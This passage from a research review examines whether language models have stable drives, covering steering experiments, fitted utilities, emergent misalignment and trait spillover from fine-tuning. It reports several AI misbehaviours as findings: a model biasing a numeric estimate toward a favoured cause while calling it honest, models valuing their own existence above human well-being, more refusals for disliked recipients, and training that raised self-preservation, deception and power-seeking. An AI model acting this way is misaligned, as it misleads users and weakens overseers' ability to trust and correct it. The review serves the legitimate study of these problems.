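The researchers next steered the model along this direction while it answered 648 prompts, each asking for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk rating. Pushes toward "settled" raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the strength of the push. A push toward "open" should have lowered the average but raised it by 12 francs. The median change was zero at every strength.

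Results from the unsteered model also suggest that its wagers don't depend on this signal. Pairs of scenarios with a larger difference in projection did not have a larger difference in wagers (r = 0.07). This comparison doesn't require finding the right strength for a push.

But the steering test has a weakness. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model whether each outcome was open or settled, a strong push toward "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%. These figures are rough, because the check used a slightly different version of the direction and some prompts contained the instruction twice. Still, if the push barely changes whether the model judges an outcome to be settled, its failure to change the wagers is weaker evidence about how the model decides. The researchers steered only one layer, and only at the last token, so pushing earlier or at more tokens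 might have had a larger effect. About a quarter of the prompts also dropped out of each comparison because they lacked valid answers.

The study of risk-taking by Kocielnik and colleagues rules out more of these alternatives. The trait directions, which came from descriptions of people, affected the models enough to change their questionnaire answers. The gambling could be steered, because directions from the models' own choices changed it. A weak push doesn't explain the result, since the trait directions did no better than random ones on the gambling even at eight times the usual strength. The researchers also measured the probability of each possible answer, so they could have detected shifts too small to change the answer itself.

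They then checked whether the two kinds of direction had a hidden overlap. They took the directions that change gambling and removed everything these shared with the directions that change questionnaire answers. 92 to 97% of the effect on gambling remained, so a better estimate of the trait direction probably wouldn't control gambling either.

One group of directions seemed to be an exception. The researchers had extracted them from instructions to take or avoid risk in a particular game, such as "Flip as many cards as possible". Pushing these directions changed gambling behavior in 11 of 16 combinations of method, model and game, and questionnaire answers in 24 of 32 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, so they looked like the best candidates for a general drive toward risk.

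But an instruction to flip as many cards as possible is also an instruction to pick a large number. Kocielnik and colleagues made 12 directions for superficial cues such as quantities, task wording and answer format, and removed them from the steering directions. The directions from the models' own choices kept 74% of their effect on gambling. Those from instructions kept only 32%, because most of their apparent effect on risk-taking had been a push toward larger numbers, and what remained was not clearly larger than the effect of random directions at any strength.

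## Whether preferences fitted to choices predict other behavior

Steering requires access to a model's activations, but anyone who can send a model messages can ask it to choose between outcomes. Researchers have fitted utilities to such choices, often very closely. To be useful as drive strengths, these utilities must also predict what the model does when nobody is asking it to choose.

### Fitting utilities to choices

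In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

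They then fitted two numbers to each outcome, a mean utility μ and a spread σ. The assumption is that an outcome's utility varies around its mean from one choice to the next, following a bell curve, and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. It therefore picks x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, so it is 0.5 when z is 0 and 0.84 when z is 1. The probability grows with the difference in means and moves toward one half as the spreads increase.

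Suppose preventing a flood has a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 0.6, and funding a museum has a mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8. The square root of the sum of the squared spreads is 1, so the model picks flood prevention with probability Φ(0.8), or 0.79. If both spreads doubled, the probability would fall to 0.66. Now add a statue with a mean of −0.2 and a spread of 0.8. The formula predicts that the model will pick flood prevention over the statue 92% of the time, and researchers can check this even if the fit didn't include that pair.

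Some researchers use other formulas. The forum post *Do LLMs have stable preferences* uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is the softmax rule applied to two options. It also reports that Anthropic used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players.

With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and 1,000 fitted numbers cover all of them. That is far fewer than one number per pair, but still many more than a few drive strengths.

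Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and measured, among other things, how often a model's choices formed a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. Some models had disturbing preferences, such as valuing their own existence above human well-being.

### Choices that depend on the question

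A common objection is that a model's choices depend on how researchers ask. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes an earlier finding that the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how researchers elicited them.

A model's choices can depend more on the order of the options than on what the options are. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms on a user's behalf. The 240 pairs of rooms differed in view, floor, price and four other attributes, and the researchers fitted one weight to each attribute. Dividing an attribute's weight by the weight on price gives the amount the model would pay for it. If a harbor view adds 0.6 to a room's score and every HK$100 subtracts 0.2, the view is worth HK$300. The weights for three large models were interpretable.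 The four smaller models often picked the first room whatever it offered, and some of their weights implied that they preferred higher prices.

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, which keeps a bias toward the first option from being mistaken for a preference. A model that always picks the first option will look indifferent. But pooling also hides the bias. If a model picks the flood 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the pooled figure is 65%. That is wrong for either order, and outside an experiment the model sees the options in only one order.

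The hotel weights also changed with information about the user. The models would pay more on behalf of a business traveler whose company covered the bill and less on behalf of a student on a budget. An assistant should make that adjustment, so the change isn't a sign of incoherence, but it means the weights depend on the user as well as the model.

### A promised outcome as an incentive

Even perfectly stable choices would show only how a model ranks outcomes when asked. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly.

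They first fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes fell into four domains. Three involved saving some number of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species, and the fourth consisted of political policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model in every domain. Within each religion, nationality or species, the models almost always ranked saving more lives above saving fewer.

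According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, the models also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than people from Western Europe. If such preferences worked as motives, a model might do worse work for some people than for others, even if no one intended it.

Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and English translations of Chinese passages. The prompt described a competition and named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the model's text won. The model did each task once with an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

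The judges chose the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, leaving out ties, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6%. There was no reliable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The researchers ran three other comparisons with the same tasks and judging procedure. The table shows how often the judges preferred the text written under the first condition named:

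| Conditions compared | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome vs low-ranked outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Request for effort vs no request | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer vs "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome vs no outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

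These controls rule out three other explanations for the null result. A direct request for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve and the judges could recognize better writing. The models also wrote worse when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful, so they didn't entirely ignore sentences about the sponsor.

The texts support the judges' assessments. Asking for effort made the incident reports about 66 words longer, with more specific descriptions of the damage and more concrete plans for repair. A higher-ranked outcome changed their length by less than two words.

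Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the outcomes were too similar to make a difference. If so, pairs with a larger gap in utility should have shown a larger effect, but they found no reliable trend. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't produce an effect either.

The finding of no effect in any of the 28 combinations is weaker than it sounds, because the judges declared a tie in more than half of the comparisons, leaving an average of about 138 decided comparisons per combination. With the correction for 28 tests, a combination would have needed a win rate of roughly 63% to be statistically significant. The overall interval is better evidence, since it makes an average win rate above about 54% unlikely.

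### What the null result leaves open

The models may not have believed the promise. They could easily have taken a prompt about a sponsor who will save 60 giraffes if an essay wins for fiction. The effect of harmful outcomes doesn't show that the models believed the prompts, because training a model to avoid contributing to harm could make it write worse whether or not it believes the harm will happen. Researchers could ask each model how likely it thinks the funding is, then check whether the models that believe the promise respond to it.

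A promised outcome also requires more of a model than a direct request for effort does, because the model has to connect better writing with winning and winning with the outcome, then adjust its effort to the stakes. People do this easily, but a model may have had little training that rewarded it.

Another possibility is that a model treats the original question, about which state of the world is preferable, as an ethics question and judges which state is better. The fitted utilities would then describe its values rather than its drives, and there would be no reason to expect them to affect how well it translates Chinese.

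Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices shouldn't count as evidence that a model's preferences motivate its other behavior. That conclusion is reasonable for the models and tasks they tested. They did not test the latest frontier models because of the cost, and they note that such motives could still appear in other settings or in future models.

### When the answer itself favors an outcome

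Preferences fitted to a model's choices predict some of its other behavior. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied five frontier models whose names they withheld. They asked each model to choose one recipient from every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, 2,556 pairs in all, and turned the choices into Elo ratings. When the models ranked 36 of the recipients directly, the direct rankings closely matched the Elo rankings (ρ of 0.91 to 0.92).

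In separate conversations, a simulated user asked the models which of two recipients to donate to. Their advice correlated strongly with their own preferences (ρ between 0.94 and 0.98). The models also refused more often when the question involved recipients they liked less (ρ between 0.57 and 0.83).

The advice was an easy test, because asking which recipient a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to apply their own preferences. The refusals are somewhat stronger evidence, since nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing.

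The results changed when the recipient was unrelated to the content of the task. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and each correct answer was supposed to help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred (ρ of 0.55 and 0.64), although the differences in accuracy were small. One model tended to be less accurate for recipients it preferred, and two showed no clear relationship. On complex, multi-step tasks, preferences had no detectable effect in any model.

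Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found that a model's answer can shift when it decides where a donation goes. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models gave estimates that leaned toward the good cause. In one case, the good cause would receive the donation if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 began with 54 million and revised its estimate several times, down to 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest.

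The same researchers asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. In GPT, Gemini and some Claude models, the picks correlated with the preferences the models had stated in a separate context.

These results make it less plausible that models disregard every promised consequence, but they don't contradict Zhou and Ackerman. In the bet, a model that favors the good cause only has to move its estimate past the threshold, which is nearly the same as choosing the outcome directly. In the writing competition, it would have to produce better work, which might still not win. The bet also compared good causes with bad ones, so it resembles the test of harmful outcomes more than the test of each model's own ranking.

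In an experiment that Betley and colleagues call exploratory, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favored the recipient. Because completing the transfer also delivers the money, it would be useful to test whether the same models work harder on an unrelated task that benefits the same recipient.

### Preferences inferred from games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested a description much closer to a short list of drive strengths. Their Preference-Behavior Model scores an outcome as

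U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

Here X is the money the agent ends up with, Y is its partner's money, and E is the effect on the environment. The weight on money is m, and a is the fraction of that weight placed on the partner's money. The weight on avoiding inequality is q, which is negative if the agent seeks inequality, and the weight on the environment is e. The absolute values of m, q and e must add up to 1, which fixes the scale.

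Five more numbers describe how the agent turns these preferences into choices: how consistently it picks the best option, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one round ahead, how strongly it tends to repeat its last choice, and how often it chooses at random. An agent that contributes little to a shared project may care little about its partner or may fail to foresee the benefits, so fitting preferences alone could make poor planning look like selfishness. The data can't always distinguish these explanations, for the same reason that choices alone can't separate a reward function from a planner.

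The researchers fitted the model to the choices that three language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, made in three games of one to five rounds. In a public goods game, each of two players decides how many tokens to contribute to a project that benefits both. In a collective-risk game, the players may lose money if their joint contribution is too small. In a common-pool game, they draw on a shared resource that can collapse. Each language model played with a partner that followed a fixed rule, which was stated in the prompt.

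The language models also completed 15 sets of choices outside the games. Ten were already established in economics and psychology, and the researchers designed the other five. In a typical task, the model divided money between itself and someone else.

Preferences fitted to the separate tasks were quite different from those fitted to the games. In the separate tasks, all three models gave about equal weight to their own money and the other party's, so a, the weight on the other party's money, was close to 0.5. In every game, a was close to zero. Suppose contributing one token costs a player a net 0.4 tokens and earns the partner 0.8. If only money matters, a player with a at 0.5 contributes, because the weighted gain is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A player with a at zero keeps the token, because contributing would lose 0.4. The separate tasks would therefore predict cooperation where the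 games suggest selfishness. The weight on the environment was also much lower in the games.

Poor planning doesn't explain the gap. In the final round there was nothing left to plan for, but the models still earned more for themselves than their choices in the separate tasks predicted.

Preferences fitted in one game carried over to another much better. The researchers instructed the models to adopt 23 different sets of priorities, such as caring only about the environment. They then fitted all the numbers in one game and used them unchanged to predict choices in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those of a benchmark based on the instructed priorities and optimal play. Numbers fitted in the collective-risk game gave the best predictions, perhaps because that game shares features with both of the others.

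However, both games included the same instruction, so some of what carried over may have come from the instruction rather than from a disposition of the model. The effect of an instruction also varied by game. When the researchers told the models to care only about the environment, the average fitted weight on it was 0.99 in the collective-risk game, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. The models played only with scripted partners, and each game and instruction had only one wording, so it is unclear how well the predictions would hold if the models played with people or the rules were described differently.

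### Reports of motivation

Asking models how motivated they are would be simpler. Nahum and colleagues asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate their motivation for a wide range of tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings were fairly stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 when a model rated the same tasks twice.

The ratings also predicted choices in separate sessions. The researchers offered a model two tasks and told it to choose one and do it. When a model chose the same task twice, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a related pattern, in which models prefer questions that call for the kinds of output they produce when given complete freedom.

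Higher ratings also went with better work and more apparent effort. This may not conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's null result, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks, including counting from one to a billion and actions that require a body. A language model will do these badly and may also rate them low, even if its motivation has no influence on its work. Task category alone accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only what was at stake, so differences in task difficulty couldn't produce a correlation.

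Nahum and colleagues also ran a version that kept the task the same, and its results were closer to finding no effect. Promising $1,000 for one of two tasks, or threatening punishment over it, made models much more likely to select that task but did not reliably improve their work. The main exception was a threat to take money away, which consistently led to longer answers. Incentives therefore affected models' choice of task more reliably than their performance, which resembles the difference Slama and colleagues found between advice and performance.

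The value of a self-report also depends on when researchers collect it. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, by Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), found that some of the agreement between a model's reports and its behavior in the same session came from the shared context. Giving models a persona made their reports more stable across sessions but no better at predicting behavior.

Models can also be poor at reporting the trade-offs behind their own decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four models information about patients and had them diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. Separately, the models estimated the probability of the disease. The researchers then fitted relative penalties for a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral. For example, if the penalty for missing a disease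 is four times that for a false alarm, and the penalty for deferring is half that for a false alarm, the best policy is to rule the disease out when its probability is below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50%, and defer in between.

The fitted costs reproduced 61 to 82% of each model's decisions, while the costs the models reported when asked reproduced only 24 to 60%. Part of this advantage is an artifact. In some settings the models almost always deferred, and a low enough cost of deferral will reproduce that without capturing subtler trade-offs.

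### Finding where a description stops working

Yamin and colleagues found that a small change to the prompt made their fitted costs unreliable. When they added a probability of disease, even a model's own earlier estimate, the models deferred less often and the fitted costs changed. The costs fitted to the original prompt therefore did not predict how much the models would benefit from learning the true probabilities (the correlation between predicted and actual benefit was −0.26). When the researchers instead told the models which costs to use, the correlation was 0.56.

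The numbers in a short description may thus predict behavior well in one family of tasks and fail outside it, much as one measure of hunger in Miller's rats could not substitute for the others. Superficial similarity is a poor guide to which tasks belong to the same family. Dividing money in a one-off task looks a lot like the final round of a public goods game, but preferences fitted to such tasks predicted choices in the games badly. Choices in one game predicted choices in another fairly well, even though managing a shared resource looks less like a public goods game. In the experiment by Cook and colleagues, disguising the task changed how models divided the money.

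To find where fitted preferences stop predicting behavior, researchers have to hold out whole kinds of task, as Abels and colleagues did with their games, instead of a few more choices of the kind used in the fit. Zhou and Ackerman's utilities predicted held-out choices of the same kind with 94.4% accuracy but gave no useful prediction of how well the models would write. A developer who wants to know whether a model will do worse work for a cause it ranks low therefore has to measure the quality of that work directly.

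## Whether training one trait moves the others along shared axes

Developers shape a model's motivation mainly by training it. If a few drives underlie many traits, training one trait should also shift the others in a predictable pattern. When inducing one trait changes another, researchers call the change spillover.

Suppose each extra unit of a drive toward status raises boasting by 0.8, power-seeking by 0.6 and flattery by 0.5. If training a model to boast raises the drive by one unit, power-seeking rises by 0.6 and flattery by 0.5. If training it to compete raises the drive by two units, power-seeking rises by 1.2 and flattery by 1.0. The ratio of the rise in power-seeking to the rise in flattery stays at 6 to 5 as long as the training acts only through this drive.

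With k drives, the spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A→B) = p₁(A)l₁(B) + … + pₖ(A)lₖ(B)

Here p₁(A) is how much training trait A raises the first drive, and l₁(B) is how strongly trait B depends on that drive. Twenty-four traits have 552 possible spillovers. Three drives would reproduce them all from 144 numbers, or from 72 if training a trait raises each drive in proportion to how strongly the trait depends on it. In that case, training A would also change B as much as training B changes A.

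Spillover isn't always evidence of shared drives. Training might shift the same traits in the same way whatever the developer was trying to teach.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

An accidental discovery made this question urgent. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

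The content of the code can't be the whole explanation. The model did not become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained it on secure code, or on the same insecure code with the user asking for it, for example for teaching. They suspect the difference comes from the intent the training answers seem to reveal. They also suggest that the same features inside the network contribute to many kinds of harmful behavior, so strengthening one of these behaviors by teaching insecure code would affect the others.

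The models also gave more misaligned answers when a question resembled the training data, for instance when it asked for the answer as a Python string. A single stronger drive toward harm doesn't easily explain why the strength of the effect depended on context.

### Training as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this kind of spillover. While learning to predict text, a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training then works like evidence about which character the assistant is. Each training example makes characters who would give its answer more likely and others less likely.

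One can write this with Bayes's rule. Suppose the model starts with a 98% probability that the assistant is conscientious and 2% that it is malicious. A conscientious assistant would add an unrequested security flaw 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one such example, the probability of the malicious character is

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01)

or just over 50%. If the user had asked for insecure code, and both characters would supply it 90% of the time, the probability would stay at 2%. Real training moves in much smaller steps, but the example shows why the user's request could matter so much.

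Some evidence for the theory comes from inside the network. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o in which a feature that is active on quotes from morally questionable characters was more active in misaligned versions of the model. Strengthening or suppressing this feature changed how misaligned the model was. Activations also shift along persona vectors, both when a prompt asks for a trait and when training instills it.

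The theory implies that training one trait will move another if the two occur together in the characters in the model's training data. It doesn't imply that there are only a few axes, because characters can differ in many ways. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behavior its persona explains. In the forum version of the post, *the persona selection model*, they add that the assistant need not be one coherent character in every context.

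### One kind of misalignment or several

If emergent misalignment came from a single drive toward harm, different training data should strengthen the same direction in the activations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) found that whether the directions match depends on the data. In the open model Olmo 3.1 32B, training on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice produced similar misalignment directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77. The average similarity between the directions from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04.

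Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction from its activations lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model's activations instead raised the rate to 15.3%, which is hard to explain if training had strengthened the same drive in both models.

Li and colleagues could also predict where misalignment would appear before they trained anything. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how far its activation in the original model was from the average activation of the training prompts. The greater the distance, the less harmful the trained model's answers were, with an average ρ of −0.73. They calculated this correlation at the best layer, using averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

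They argue that this pattern counts against the persona explanation, because models prompted to be evil didn't show it (average ρ of −0.08). But the results varied widely between models, with a ρ of −0.66 in Olmo, almost the same as after training on insecure code, and +0.69 in Google's Gemma. A defender of the persona selection model can also reply that a network may play different characters in different contexts. The removal experiment is therefore better evidence against a single drive than the comparison with prompted models is.

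Fine-tuned models may still share some components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared their attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Three of the five highest-ranked head locations recurred in every fine-tuned model. Surface features of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), response length was the main reason a few good examples seemed to undo misalignment almost immediately.

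Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, asked how much a single misalignment score leaves out. They fine-tuned eight open models separately on each of 13 data sets and measured eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, in all 104 resulting models. They compared these profiles with the usual measure, the share of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions.

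The single rate tracked the average change across the eight behaviors well (ρ = 0.84), but it left 40.5% of the variation in the profiles unexplained. Extending the test to 56 questions only reduced this to 35.8%. The rate accounted for 79% of the variation in anti-human sentiment but only 28% of the variation in deception. Of 1,317 pairs of models with the same rate, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result. A developer could use the single rate to judge roughly how badly training had gone wrong, but would need to test for deception separately.

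### Twenty-four traits and four ways to induce them

Studies of emergent misalignment start from harmful training data. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, looked at spillover more generally. They chose 24 traits, such as narcissism, cooperation, caring about animals and claiming to be sentient, and induced each one separately in four ways:

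- a system prompt, meaning a standing instruction to show the trait
- eight examples of the trait in the prompt
- supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate 50 example answers
- reinforcement learning, with a judge model's score for the trait as the reward

The researchers used three models: Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of the same model, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They applied each method to at least two of them, for a total of 240 runs, and excluded 24 runs in which the intended trait barely moved. They measured spillover in standard deviations of the judge's scores for individual answers, after a transformation that stretches the ends of the scale. The average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the intended one.

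The language model GPT-5.6-luna judged all the answers. A second model scored 1,200 of them and agreed closely with the first (ρ = 0.92), but people made only spot checks.

To look for shared axes, Hunter and colleagues treated the 73 to 89 altered versions of each model as psychologists treat a sample of people. They ran a factor analysis on the 19 traits that correspond most directly to human personality. Three factors accounted for about half of the variance. The table shows the traits with the highest loadings, which are the correlations between a trait and a factor:

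| Factor | Main traits and their loadings |
|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism 0.86, claiming superintelligence 0.85, risk affinity 0.83, power-seeking 0.81, sycophancy 0.73 |
| Care | Agreeableness 0.88, caring about the user 0.83, punitiveness −0.68, caring about animals 0.59 |
| Principle | Honesty and humility 0.92, cooperation 0.78, rule-based ethics 0.75 |

The factors' short names are only labels for their main traits. All three factors appeared in all three models. Their similarity across models was at least 0.92 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while shuffled data exceeded 0.58 only 5% of the time, so the factors are unlikely to be accidents of one model. The number of factors is less certain. A standard test supported four for Nemotron, and when the analysis included only the supervised fine-tuning runs that increased a trait, the evidence supported only one or two.

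Self-preservation belongs to none of the three factors. Its largest loading, averaged over the three models, was −0.07, so a model's position on the factors would barely help predict it. Yet training models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations, and harmless training raised it more often than any other trait the researchers considered concerning. A developer who monitored only the three factors could easily miss a change in one of the traits that matter most for safety.

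### Forecasting spillover

Hunter and colleagues tried several ways to forecast the spillover from supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how well each forecast ranked the results:

| Basis of the forecast | ρ |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Average spillover from training other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait | 0.42 |
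| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data chosen to teach no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| Predictions by the model about itself | 0.24 |
| The reverse spillover, from B to A | 0.18 |

Running the training on a different model gave the best forecast. This takes a lot of compute, but a developer could try new training data on a small model before using it on a large one. Forecasting from a system prompt takes less compute because it requires no training.

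Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the human correlation for every pair of traits from decades of personality research. For the pairs with the strongest human evidence, ρ rose to about 0.41. Models therefore seem to inherit part of the structure of human personality. This partly supports the persona selection model, but the theory doesn't explain why different training methods have such different side effects.

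The poor result for reverse spillover is a problem for the simplest account of shared drives, under which spillover should be symmetric. Training models to be honest and humble lowered their narcissism by 0.59, as human psychology would suggest, but training them to be narcissistic lowered their honesty and humility by only 0.08. Spillover was much closer to symmetric under reinforcement learning (ρ = 0.56).

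### Drift

The forecast in the third row of the table ignores which trait the researchers trained. To predict how training cooperation will change care for the user, it uses the average change in care for the user across all the other training runs. Hunter and colleagues call this average drift.

Drift alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose training three different traits changes care for the user by −0.9, −1.0 and −1.1, and changes claims of sentience by 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Always predicting −1.0 for care and 0.7 for sentience would give a ρ of about 0.9 across the six results. These predictions would be useful, but they would contain no information about how one trait affects another.

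If different models drift in similar ways, each will predict the others well even when the links between particular traits differ completely from model to model. Shared drift could therefore account for much of the 0.71. The forecasts from human correlations assign the same number to the effect of A on B and the effect of B on A, so they can't represent a general decline in care combined with a general rise in claims of sentience. Their low score may therefore understate how well they capture the links between traits. Drift could also explain some of the asymmetry.

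The three factors are less vulnerable to this objection because Hunter and colleagues subtracted each method's average spillover before the factor analysis. As a result, the factors account for about half of the change that remains after the subtraction, rather than half of the total change.

Qwen3.5-9B drifted back toward its base model. Across the 24 traits, the drift's correlation with the difference between the base and finished models was 0.88, or 0.72 after allowing for a general pull toward the middle of the scale. This is probably because almost any further training partly undoes the training that made the model an assistant. Fine-tuning on data chosen to teach nothing in particular had similar but weaker effects. It lowered care for the user by 0.34, compared with an average of 0.99 when the researchers trained other traits.

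### Looking for the factors in activations

If the behavioral factors reflect drives inside the network, training opposite traits should move its activations in opposite directions. Hunter and colleagues tested this in an earlier version of the experiment, with a smaller Qwen model, a slightly different list of traits and six behavioral factors. They fine-tuned the model on each of 24 traits, then measured how its average activation on 50 neutral prompts changed.

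For all 276 pairs of traits, the changes that training made to the activations had a positive cosine similarity. This was largely because the changes shared a general effect of fine-tuning, which made up about half the length of each one. Even with this shared part removed, traits that were opposites in behavior were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs. Of the six behavioral factors, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.

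The test may have missed some structure in the activations because it used neutral prompts, which are unlikely to elicit spite or cooperation. Prompts that do elicit these traits might reveal more. For now, the factors summarize how the models' behavior changes, and there is little evidence that each one corresponds to a quantity the network computes.

### Values from Anthropic's constitution

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) had more success with activations. They took 66 values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding a preachy tone, from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained four base models, two Olmo and two Qwen, on one value at a time and measured the effect on the other values.

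They used supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 example answers for each of the 66 values. They also used direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. This used 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values, since existing data contained too few pairs for the other 17.

To measure the results, they gave the models 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. If a is a model's score for a value before training and a′ is its score afterward, the effect of training is

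(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as 0.5 because it closes half of the gap to 1, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5 because it covers half of the distance to 0. On average, training on a value closed 26 to 42% of the gap for that value, depending on the model and method.

The researchers then tried to predict the effects on other values from measurements they could make before training. They computed several representations of each value, including a persona vector, and took the cosine similarity between each pair of values. The best measures based on activations had a rank correlation with the effects of ρ = 0.45. The similarity between written descriptions of the values, which earlier researchers had used to classify them, reached only 0.05, so a developer can't tell which values will affect each other by comparing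 the wording of a constitution. Comparing example answers worked considerably better than comparing descriptions, but not as well as comparing activations.

No similarity measure could reach a ρ of 1, because A is always as similar to B as B is to A, while the effects of training can differ between the two directions. Liu and colleagues estimated the highest possible score at about 0.89 by averaging the two effects for each pair and correlating these averages with the original effects. The effects can be far from symmetric even with a ceiling this high. If r is the correlation between the effects in the two directions, the ceiling is roughly √((1 + r)/2), so a ceiling of 0.89 implies an r of about 0.58, and even an r of zero would give a ceiling of 0.71. The gap between 0.45 and 0.89 leaves room for improvement, but the ceiling is weak evidence that the values share symmetric axes.

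The effects were very similar across models trained with the same method, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.94. Between the two methods, the correlations were only 0.58 to 0.69, even for the same base model. Hunter and colleagues found the same pattern for supervised fine-tuning, whose effects were easier to predict from another model than from another method. Drift may contribute to the agreement between models here as well.

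Similarity between persona vectors also predicted how well models resisted answers that violated their trained values, an outcome Liu and colleagues hadn't used to choose their measures. They trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a violating answer into the conversation and checked whether the model went along with it. Models resisted better when the persona vectors for their six values were more similar to one another (ρ = 0.43). Similarity between the descriptions had no clear relationship with resistance.

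The researchers also used persona vectors to sort 266 groups of values from Anthropic's study of real conversations into four clusters, which they call attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. These clusters matched the effects of training better than the headings in the original study did. But four clusters from a second model overlapped only slightly with the first four, scoring 0.24 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The similarities between the groups of values correlated at 0.82 across the two models. Values that are close together in one model therefore seem to be close together in the other, but there may be no natural way to divide the values into four kinds.

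The scores may partly measure how consistently Qwen-3.6-27B interprets each value, because the same model wrote the example answers for fine-tuning, generated the scenarios and scored the results.

### Why training cooperation had harmful side effects

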